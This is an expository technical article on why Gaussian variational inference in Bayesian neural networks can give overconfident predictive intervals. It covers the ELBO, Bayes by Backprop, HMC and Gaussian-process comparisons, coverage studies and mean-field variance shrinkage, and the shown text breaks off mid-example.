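# Overconfident predictive intervals from Gaussian variational inference in Bayesian neural networks, and the effect of initialisation

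## How a Gaussian over network weights becomes a predictive interval

Ordinary training gives each of a neural network's weights, its adjustable numbers, a single value. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so its predictions come with a range. That range should be wide at a new input if many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but give different predictions there. Nobody can compute the correct distribution exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners commonly approximate it with a Gaussian, which they fit by variational inference. The resulting intervals are sometimes overconfident, meaning that they are too narrow or centred in the wrong place, so the true curve runs outside them. The cause may be the Gaussian shape, the objective that training maximises, or the values from which training started.

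### Prior, likelihood and exact posterior

Take a regression problem with data $D$, a set of $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, and a network that computes a curve $f_w(x)$ from an input $x$ and a vector of weights $w$. (The constants that each unit adds, its biases, count as weights here.)

The modeller chooses the prior $p(w)$ over the weights before looking at the data, usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The width of the prior can strongly affect the spread of the network's predictions. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a standard normal prior on every weight. Before any data arrive, the network's output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is far too large for data on a scale of about one. They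 avoid this by dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer.

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed data if $w$ were the right weights. In regression the usual assumption is that each measurement equals the curve plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, which gives

$$\log p(D \mid w) = -\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(y_n - f_w(x_n)\bigr)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

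A high likelihood therefore means a small squared error. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the exact posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

To predict at a new input, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability.

The numerator can be computed for any particular $w$ with one pass through the data, but the integral in the denominator is intractable. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) give two reasons for this in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*: the very large number of weights and a functional form that does not lend itself to exact integration. Even for a small network, summing over a grid of weight values is infeasible. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight would have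 $10^{151}$ points.

### The Gaussian family and the ELBO

Variational inference replaces the integration with an optimisation, which searches a chosen family of tractable distributions for the one closest to the exact posterior. Here the distributions are Gaussians over the weights, $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

A full-covariance Gaussian allows any two weights to vary together. For the toy network, it needs 151 means and 11,476 distinct covariance entries. The mean-field version makes the weights independent, so $\Sigma$ is diagonal and each weight has one mean $\mu_i$ and one standard deviation $\sigma_i$, for a total of 302 numbers. Full covariance is impractical for larger networks. The biggest network that Blundell and colleagues trained had 2.4 million weights, so mean-field needs 4.8 million numbers, while a full covariance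 matrix would have nearly three trillion distinct entries. Both kinds of Gaussian have a single peak, but the exact posterior of a neural network has many, as *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) points out.

"Closest" needs a definition, and variational inference uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\bigr].$$

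The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Swapping them changes its value. In this order the average runs over weights drawn from $q$, so the divergence barely penalises $q$ for missing regions where the posterior has mass and $q$ has none. This is one reason the fitted Gaussian tends to be narrow in weight space, although Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that its predictions can still be too uncertain.

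The definition contains the posterior, which nobody can evaluate. Bayes' rule gets round this. Substituting $\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$ and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\bigr).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so maximising the ELBO minimises the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the equation also shows that the ELBO can never exceed $\log p(D)$. It is called the evidence lower bound because $p(D)$ is known as the evidence.

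The first term of the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood, rewards fit. Under Gaussian noise it equals, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[\bigl(y_n - \mathbb{E}_q f_w(x_n)\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_q f_w(x_n)\Bigr].$$

The expected log-likelihood term penalises both the mean curve's distance from the data and the curve's spread at the training inputs. It does not directly penalise spread elsewhere, but the same weights produce the whole curve, so a change in one region usually affects others.

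The second term holds $q$ near the prior. With a mean-field Gaussian and a prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_0^2)$ on each weight it has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr) = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \sigma_0^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\right].$$

A weight whose distribution stays at its prior adds nothing to the KL penalty. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, narrowing a weight's standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8, and also moving its mean to 1 adds another 0.5. The logarithm in the penalty grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, which stops the Gaussian from collapsing to a point.

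None of this guarantees a good approximation. Foong and colleagues distinguish two conditions for one. The variational family must contain a distribution that is close to the exact posterior in the respects that matter for prediction, and the method must select such a distribution. A mean-field Gaussian family can fail the first condition however well the optimiser works. Even if a richer family contains a good approximation, the method may not select it.

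### One training step

Gradient ascent on the ELBO needs the derivative of an average over $q$ with respect to the parameters of $q$ itself. The solution is to draw noise from a fixed distribution and build the weights out of it, so that the parameters enter only through an ordinary formula that one can differentiate. Blundell and colleagues named their version Bayes by Backprop. It stores two numbers per weight, the mean $\mu$ and a parameter $\rho$ that sets the standard deviation through

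$$\sigma = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(\rho)\bigr).$$

The optimiser can give $\rho$ any real value and $\sigma$ stays positive. The standard deviation is 0.69 at $\rho = 0$, 0.049 at $\rho = -3$ and 0.0067 at $\rho = -5$. When $\rho$ is far below zero, $\sigma$ is nearly $\exp(\rho)$, so lowering $\rho$ by one divides the standard deviation by about 2.7.

A step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a vector $\epsilon$ of independent standard normal noise, one number per weight.
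2. Form the weights $w = \mu + \log(1 + \exp(\rho)) \circ \epsilon$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = -3$ that draws $\epsilon = 1.2$ takes the value 0.558.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss $\ell = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$. Averaged over draws, this is the ELBO with its sign reversed.
4. Compute the gradients
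$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 + \exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \rho}.$$
5. Subtract a small multiple of $\Delta_\mu$ from $\mu$ and of $\Delta_\rho$ from $\rho$.

Both gradients contain the factor $\partial \ell / \partial w$, which standard backpropagation supplies, so the method fits into existing software with little change. A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased gradient. Over many steps, the likelihood lowers $\rho$ for weights where noise worsens the fit, while the $\log q(w)$ term raises it, because a wider Gaussian has a lower log density on average. Weights that the data barely constrain stay close to the prior. Every weight needs a starting $\mu$ and $\rho$, and the choice of these values can affect the final intervals.

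When a large dataset is split into $M$ equal batches and each step uses only one, the KL term must be scaled down, or the prior would be counted $M$ times in each pass. The simplest choice is to weight the KL term by $1/M$ in every batch. Blundell and colleagues also had good results with weights that halve from one batch to the next, so that the prior dominates early in each pass and the data later. These weights also sum to one, so the objective over a full pass is still the standard ELBO.

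### From sampled networks to intervals

After training, each weight vector drawn from $q$ defines a network with its own curve. Suppose we draw 1,000 weight vectors and evaluate each network at the same new input $x_*$. If we sort the 1,000 values and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25, the rest span a 95% function interval, which is a range for the value of the underlying curve at $x_*$. Many authors instead plot the mean plus and minus two standard deviations, which gives nearly the same interval when the values are roughly Gaussian.

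An observation interval is a range for a new measurement at $x_*$, and measurements carry noise. To get one, add an independent noise draw with standard deviation $s$ to each of the 1,000 values before sorting. The variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \mathrm{Var}_q f_w(x_*) + s^2.$$

The function interval and the observation interval are easy to confuse, which can hide overconfidence. If the correct standard deviation of the curve at one input is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the 95% function interval should extend 0.20 either side of the mean, and the observation interval 0.62. An approximation that halves the curve's standard deviation shrinks the function interval to 0.10 either side but the observation interval only to 0.60, so a check against noisy measurements would hardly reveal the error.

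Blundell and colleagues showed the method working on a network trained on noisy points from a wavy curve. They plotted the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the predictions, and it widened where there were no data. When an ordinary network was trained on the same points to predict a mean and a variance, its predicted variance shrank towards zero in those regions, and it produced only one of many possible extrapolations.

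### Where the method came from

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed replacing a network's single weight vector with a Gaussian distribution that has a separate mean and variance for each weight, before the method had its current name. They came to it from data compression, arguing that a network generalises well if its weights take few bits to describe. The loss they minimised, expected misfit plus the KL divergence to the prior, is the negative ELBO up to constants. For networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, they could compute the expected squared error without sampling. On a task with 105 training molecules and 521 weights, their best network had a relative test error of 0.286, where 1 is the error from guessing the mean. The same network had a relative error of 0.967 without noise or penalty,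 and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay.

Hinton and van Camp also ran into two difficulties that have lasted. The first was that, with the KL term at full strength from the outset, the optimiser quickly settled on weights that carried almost no information and gave a constant output. They avoided this by multiplying the term by a factor, the KL weight, that rose from 0.05 to 1 during training, but the useless solution still had the lowest loss, which they called a serious embarrassment. The second was that a diagonal covariance ignores correlations between weights, and David MacKay had told them that these are significant in a Gaussian built around an ordinarily trained network. They hoped that training the Gaussian directly would make the weights more independent, but admitted that they did not know how much they lost by ignoring the correlations.

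The method saw little use for eighteen years. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, blamed the integrals, which had to be derived anew for even the simplest architectures, and in 2011 replaced them with random draws from a diagonal Gaussian. This made the method usable on a speech recognition network with 139,536 weights, where it cut the phoneme error rate from 27.1% under maximum likelihood to 23.8%. But the gradient for the variances was an approximation, and for prediction Graves recommended the single most probable weight vector, which gives good point predictions but no interval from the weights. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues removed the bias from the gradients with the sampling step above and used the spread of the weights in prediction. They knew that variational methods had a reputation for underestimating uncertainty, but reported that this had not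 caused them problems in practice. The formulation has hardly changed since. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) uses the same diagonal Gaussian and ELBO for spiking networks.

### Two references for the exact posterior

To judge whether a fitted Gaussian is too narrow, researchers mostly compare it with one of two substitutes for the exact posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior without assuming any shape for it. It treats the weight vector as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, uses the gradient to simulate its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. These steps use only the product $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, so the algorithm never has to compute the intractable integral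 that normalises the posterior. If the algorithm runs long enough, the samples follow the exact posterior.

Running HMC for long enough can take a great deal of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on modern image and text classifiers with 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They use HMC to evaluate other methods and don't propose it for practical use. They also tested whether independent runs agreed by comparing the variation between runs with the variation within each. The runs nearly agreed on about 91% of predicted probabilities for the image task and 98% for the text task, but agreed much less on some individual weights. HMC is therefore a more trustworthy reference for predictions than for weights, which suits a study of intervals. Judged against HMC, standard variational inference was further from the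 exact predictions than deep ensembles, a simple method that trains several ordinary networks and pools their predictions.

Another approach is to make the network infinitely wide, so that its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process and exact inference is possible. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The output of a network with random weights is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the prior variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width of the layer, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended this argument from one hidden layer to many by taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian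 Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence when all the widths grow together.

The prior then reduces to a covariance function $K(x, x')$, which depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the prior variances. The posterior for the curve at $x_*$ is a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = K(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

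where $K$ on its own is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of covariances between them and $x_*$, $y$ the vector of measurements and $I$ the identity matrix. These formulas give a function interval directly, and adding $s^2$ to the variance gives an observation interval. There is no training and no starting point.

Matthews and colleagues tested how well the Gaussian process limit describes finite-width networks by comparing it with long sampling runs, including HMC, on networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, a yacht-design problem that had the most input variables (six), the finite network predicted better than the infinite one. On one dataset of 100 points, the sampler took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds.

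HMC can be wrong because it is stopped too soon, and the limiting Gaussian process because it assumes infinite width. Since these errors have different sources, agreement between the two methods is hard to explain unless both are near the exact posterior. Foong and colleagues found the two almost indistinguishable for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and two clusters of data. Both gave a function interval that was markedly wider between the clusters than at them. With the same network and prior, the mean-field Gaussian gave an interval that was as narrow between the clusters as it was beside the data.

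## What it means for an interval to miss the true function

Foong and colleagues compared the mean-field interval with the interval from the exact posterior, but this comparison does not show whether either one contained the true curve. An approximate interval can be narrower than the exact one and still contain the curve, and the exact interval can miss it.

### Coverage and three comparisons

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the value they should contain. For a method's 95% intervals, coverage should be 95%, which is called the nominal level. Coverage of 70% would mean the intervals are overconfident, and coverage close to 100% would mean they are wider than necessary.

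How often an interval misses the true function depends on which cases are counted. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) averages over the training data, the random choices made in training (including the starting values) and the new test point. An average over test points can hide a local failure. Suppose a 95% interval always contains the true function over nine tenths of the input range, but only half the time in the remaining tenth, where there are no data and the user most needs the interval. Its average coverage is still exactly 95%. No method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions about the data.

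A study can compare a fitted interval with three things. The most direct check on overconfidence is whether the function interval contains the true curve, but this requires knowing the curve, which in practice means simulating the data. With real data, one can usually only check whether the observation interval contains new measurements. A study can also compare the approximate posterior with the exact one, or with a long HMC run that stands in for it, but this measures how well the inference worked, not whether the interval contains the truth. *Variational predictive resampling* (2026), which deals with simpler regression models than neural networks, uses coverage on simulated data and distance from a sampling reference on real data.

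### How noise can hide a missed curve

Suppose that at some input the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted curve lies 0.3 below the true one, and the fitted Gaussian gives the curve a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% function interval then extends about 0.1 on either side of the fitted curve, so the true curve lies about 0.2 above its upper end.

The observation interval has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.502$ and extends 0.985 either side of the fitted curve. New measurements scatter around the true curve, 0.3 above the middle of this interval. The probability that one falls inside is

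$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.985 - 0.3}{0.5}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.985 - 0.3}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(1.37) - \Phi(-2.57) \approx 0.91,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The observation interval therefore covers about 91% of measurements, close to the nominal 95%, while the function interval misses the curve completely.

This undercoverage would take a lot of data to detect. Of 100 test measurements at this input, about nine would fall outside the observation interval on average, instead of five, but a perfectly calibrated interval would also miss nine or more about 6% of the time. The direction of the misses is stronger evidence, since 8.5% of measurements fall above the interval and only 0.5% below. But this asymmetry can cancel out when misses are pooled across inputs, if the fitted curve is too low at some and too high at others. The failure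 would be obvious with less noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same fitted curve and function interval would give an observation interval that covers only 21% of measurements.

### Why exact inference does not guarantee coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, which describes uncertainty about the true function given one fixed dataset. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that would contain the truth over many datasets generated from the same true function. If the true function were repeatedly drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, exact 95% credible intervals would contain the truth in 95% of the draws. For any particular true function, coverage can be higher or lower.

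A model with a single unknown number shows how large the difference can be. The prior for the number is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we take one measurement $y$ whose noise also has standard deviation 1. The exact posterior is normal with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the 95% credible interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. If the true value is 0, this interval contains it in 99.4% of repeated measurements. If the true value is 3, which is unlikely under the prior, the interval contains it in only 41%. This low coverage comes from the prior, which moves the interval's centre halfway from $y$ to 0, and not from an error in the inference.

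A neural network's prior is on its weights, and there is little reason to expect the true curve to be a typical draw from it. Haußmann and colleagues explain that, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, until credible intervals have the right coverage. But the theorem assumes a correct model and certain regularity conditions, and it concerns the exact posterior, so a fitted approximation may have the wrong coverage however much data there is.

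### Too narrow, wrong centre or wrong model

A 95% function interval misses when the fitted curve is more than 1.96 fitted standard deviations from the truth. In the example with noise of 0.5, the distance is 0.3 and the fitted standard deviation 0.05, a ratio of six. The ratio alone does not show whether the distance is too large or the standard deviation too small. To find out, one has to know the exact posterior:

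- If the exact posterior has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.2, its interval extends 0.39 either side and contains the curve. The approximation is too narrow.
- If the exact posterior also has a standard deviation of 0.05 but its centre is on the true curve, the approximation has the right width and the wrong centre.
- If the exact posterior is the same as the approximation, better inference cannot help. Either the model is wrong or this is one of the occasional misses that even a good 95% interval must have.

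A wrong model can give narrow intervals even when inference is exact. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, drew 500 noisy points from the curve $x^2 - 2x - 1$ and fitted a straight line to them with exact Bayesian inference. The 95% credible interval for the slope ran from −1.96 to −1.79. That interval is narrow even though no straight line can follow the curve, and more data would only narrow it further. A neural network is far more flexible, but it can fail in a similar way if the modeller assumes the wrong noise level or a prior that makes the true curve very unlikely.

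In a simulation, one can also check whether the intervals are centred correctly by repeating the fit on many datasets. At each input, one subtracts the true value from the fitted value and divides by the fitted standard deviation. If the uncertainty is right and roughly Gaussian, the results should have mean zero and standard deviation one across datasets. A mean far from zero indicates a systematic shift in the centre, and a standard deviation above one indicates intervals that are too narrow for the scatter in the fits. This check is useful even when coverage looks right, because a wide enough interval can contain the true value despite a badly shifted centre.

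### Scoring an interval

It is easy to get the right coverage with useless intervals. A method could give an infinitely wide interval in 95% of cases and an absurd one in the rest. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval $[l, u]$ with nominal level $1 - \alpha$ and a true value $z$, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l - z)\,\mathbf{1}[z < l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(z - u)\,\mathbf{1}[z > u],$$

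where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. At the 95% level $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs 40. If the truth is 1.5, the interval $[1.0, 1.4]$ scores $0.4 + 40 \times 0.1 = 4.4$. The interval $[0.7, 1.7]$ is more than twice as wide but contains the truth, so it scores only 1.0.

A single score means little, because the best interval in any one case has zero width and sits exactly on the truth. Averaged over many cases, the score is lowest for an interval that runs from the true 2.5% point to the true 97.5% point of the quantity's distribution, so exaggerating or understating the uncertainty raises the average. The score can apply to function intervals if the true function is known, and to observation intervals otherwise.

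Deshpande and colleagues note that papers often report two other measures by default, root mean squared error and test log-likelihood. The first measures the typical distance between the predicted mean and the test measurements. It does not depend on the width of the interval, so in the example with noise of 0.5 and a fitted curve that is off by 0.3, it is 0.58 whatever standard deviation the method gives the curve.

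Test log-likelihood is the average log density that the predictive distribution gives to held-out measurements. It depends on the width of the function interval, but noise can make the effect tiny. In the same example, the expected log-likelihood is −0.904 when the curve's fitted standard deviation is 0.05. Raising that standard deviation to 0.3 widens the function interval to 0.59 either side, which easily contains the true curve, but improves the expected log-likelihood only to −0.880.

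A higher test log-likelihood also does not mean that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues showed this with ten points from a straight line and a model of the correct form. They fitted a Gaussian to the posterior and then inflated its variance. Some of the inflated versions had a higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, although they were further from it. An approximation that is too narrow can also score higher. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared probabilistic backpropagation with HMC on a regression with a gap in the data. Probabilistic backpropagation gave nearly the same mean curve as HMC but far less uncertainty, and it scored −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC. HMC scored lower because it was uncertain in the gap, where the mean curve happened to be right.

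The two default measures can rank the same curves differently. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to noisy points from a sine wave. One recovered the wave with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but its noise level was fixed far too high. The other returned a nearly flat line with an error of 0.737, but had a much better test log-likelihood.

### Coverage in the simulations of 2019 to 2022

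Yao and colleagues compared HMC with eight approximate inference methods and two non-Bayesian ones. For regression they used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, a standard normal prior on each weight and the true noise level. They ran each method from 20 random starts, kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood, and drew 500 samples for prediction.

The more revealing of the two regression tasks had 80 training points in the outer parts of the range from −6 to 6, and only two in the middle third. The true function was $-(1 + x)\sin(1.2x)$, and the noise had a variance of 0.04. Nominal 95% intervals were tested at 200 inputs across the whole range.

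| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Coverage | Average width | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Long sampling run | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | Sampling with small batches of data | 0.86 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| Ensemble | Many ordinary networks | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Black-box α-divergence | Gaussian fitted with a different divergence | 0.78 | 6.57 | 1.86 |
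| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | Simpler sampling with small batches | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.86 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | Second network that generates weights | 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | Gaussian with structured correlations | 0.64 | 1.47 | 1.70 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | More flexible than a Gaussian | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Dropout | Random removal of units | 0.60 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
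| Bayes by Backprop | Mean-field Gaussian | 0.46 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Mean-field Gaussian, fitted differently | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.92 |

Bayes by Backprop, the standard mean-field method, had barely half the coverage of HMC. Its intervals were almost as wide on average, 1.67 against 1.79, but its error was nearly three times as large. Low average width therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall in coverage. The predicted curve must have been far from the truth in places where the intervals were too narrow to make up for it. Probabilistic backpropagation's intervals were more clearly too narrow overall. Their average width was 0.81, and noise alone would make a 95% interval 0.78 wide, which leaves almost nothing for uncertainty about the curve.

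In the study's other regression task, the true curve was $0.1x^3$, the noise had a variance of 0.25, and there were no training points between −1 and 1. Every method had coverage of 1.00, although average interval widths ranged from 2.01 to 3.71. The study seems to have compared intervals that include noise with noise-free test values. The narrowest intervals are about as wide as noise alone would make them, yet the errors are as low as 0.12, far below the noise standard deviation of 0.5. Such a check is too lenient to distinguish a good approximation from a bad one.

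Each task also had only one dataset. If a fitted curve is wrong at one input, it is usually wrong at neighbouring inputs too, so 200 test points amount to far fewer independent cases. The 0.86 for HMC could come from a sound posterior whose intervals happened to miss the true function over one stretch of inputs.

*A Gentle Introduction to Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ries, 2020) compared mean-field variational inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. The true curve was $0.5x - 8x^2 - x^3 + 2x^4$, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The intervals were nominally 90%, and the coverage figures are for the training inputs only.

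| Hidden units | Variational coverage | Variational width, training / held-out inputs | MCMC coverage | MCMC width, training / held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 4.9 / 4.8 | 0.93 | 3.6 / 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 5.0 / 5.1 | 0.93 | 3.5 / 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 6.2 / 6.9 | 0.93 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 27.3 / 28.7 | 0.88 | 3.4 / 10.9 |

The variational intervals were almost equally wide at the training and held-out inputs, a problem that coverage alone does not reveal with five or ten units, where it looks acceptable. MCMC intervals were much wider at the held-out inputs, and the difference grew with the size of the network. With five units, the variational intervals were wider than the MCMC intervals at the training inputs but still covered the true function less often, which again suggests that they were poorly centred. With 50 units, they were so wide that full coverage was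 to be expected.

The 2020 figures are rough, since even a regression given the correct form of the curve had coverage of only 0.83. In *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models* (2022), Ries, Adams and colleagues repeated the regression on 100 simulated datasets with a block of inputs held out, and the regression with the correct form had nominal coverage. MCMC intervals again widened sharply in the held-out block, while variational intervals again stayed about the same width. The variational fit did not converge with 40 units, and the researchers thought that other software or another algorithm might do better.

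They also ran a classification task in which they knew the true probability of each class at every input, so they could test intervals for the underlying function directly, without measurement noise obscuring the misses. MCMC coverage was close to the nominal 90% in networks with more than two units per layer, while coverage from variational inference was well below that. The variational intervals grew much wider in larger networks, so narrow intervals alone are again unlikely to explain the low coverage.

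### Newer simulations

More recent results are mixed. In *Variational bagging* (2025), the 95% intervals from plain variational inference had less than 95% coverage in deep-network regressions whose noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. But in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), Sheinkman and Wade found that mean-field intervals often covered the true curve better than HMC intervals did.

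Sheinkman and Wade measured coverage of the true curve and of the observations separately, and left out test log-likelihood because of the problems Deshpande and colleagues described. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units on 500 noisy points from $x^2\sin(10x)$. HMC predicted the curve more accurately at every width, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow. When they trained on the middle of the input range and tested on the outer parts, HMC's coverage of the curve fell almost to zero in wide networks. With 200 units, neither method's uncertainty increased noticeably outside the training range.

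This does not show that the exact posterior is worse than its mean-field approximation. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their HMC runs failed to explore the posterior properly. They kept 1,000 to 2,000 samples after 1,000 warm-up steps, whereas Yao and colleagues ran HMC for 50,000 iterations on a network of 50 units. The model's prior may also have contributed, because it favoured noise far below the true level, which could narrow even an exact function interval. The mean-field intervals would have looked too wide if compared with these HMC runs, even though they contained the true curve more often than the HMC intervals did.

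## Why the fitted Gaussian is too narrow, and what that does to predictions

Mean-field intervals were narrower than the HMC intervals in some of these simulations and wider in others. Both results can occur because a mean-field Gaussian ignores correlations between weights. It usually gives individual weights too little variance, but a prediction depends on many weights, so the missing correlations can make the prediction's variance too small at one input and too large at another. We can calculate this effect exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

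### What the KL divergence penalises

The ELBO uses the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which is an average over $q$, so each weight value contributes $q(w)\log\bigl(q(w)/p(w \mid D)\bigr)$. If $q$ has a density of 0.1 at some weight value and the exact posterior has a density of 0.001, the contribution is $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$. If the two densities are swapped, it is only −0.005. Placing mass where the posterior has little therefore raises the divergence much more than leaving out a region where the posterior has a lot. The omission raises it only indirectly, because $q$ must integrate to one and mass missing from one region increases the density in another. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls this divergence zero-forcing because $q$ must be zero wherever the posterior is zero.

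On its own, this penalty would shrink $q$ to a point at the posterior's highest peak. A set of course notes, the University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, makes the opposing force visible by splitting the divergence into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\bigr) = -\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(w \mid D)\bigr] - H(q).$$

Here $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)]$ is the entropy of $q$, which measures how spread out it is. The first term favours putting mass on plausible weights, and the second favours a wider $q$. The best Gaussian is wide enough that widening it further would lose more by putting mass in low-density regions than it would gain in entropy.

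This keeps the fit narrow only where the posterior density falls away on either side. Minka states that when 100 identical Gaussians in a row form a plateau, the best single Gaussian is only as wide as one of them, but that cannot be right if the plateau is flat. If the Gaussians have standard deviation 1 and lie one unit apart, an approximation with standard deviation 1 has a divergence of about 3.2, while one with standard deviation 10 has a divergence of only 0.9.

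The opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over the posterior and so penalises $q$ for missing any of it. The best Gaussian under that divergence has the posterior's mean and covariance. But estimating the divergence requires samples from the posterior, as *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) points out, and the purpose of variational inference is to avoid drawing them.

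### The mean-field variance

Suppose the exact posterior is itself a Gaussian, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$. Its precision matrix is the inverse, $\Lambda = C^{-1}$. For a mean-field Gaussian with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[(\mu - m)^{\top}\Lambda(\mu - m) + \sum_i \bigl(\Lambda_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2\bigr)\Bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

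The first part is smallest when $\mu = m$, so the approximation has the right centre. Each variance appears in its own term of the sum, and setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i^2$ to zero gives $\Lambda_{ii} - 1/\sigma_i^2 = 0$, or

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

The fitted variance of weight $i$ is $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, where $\Lambda$ is the precision matrix. For a Gaussian, this is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known exactly. The correct variance, $C_{ii}$, also includes the uncertainty from not knowing them. The formula is older, but Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved in general that $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ never exceeds $C_{ii}$, and is strictly smaller for at least one weight if any weights are correlated.

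Two weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 make a simple example:

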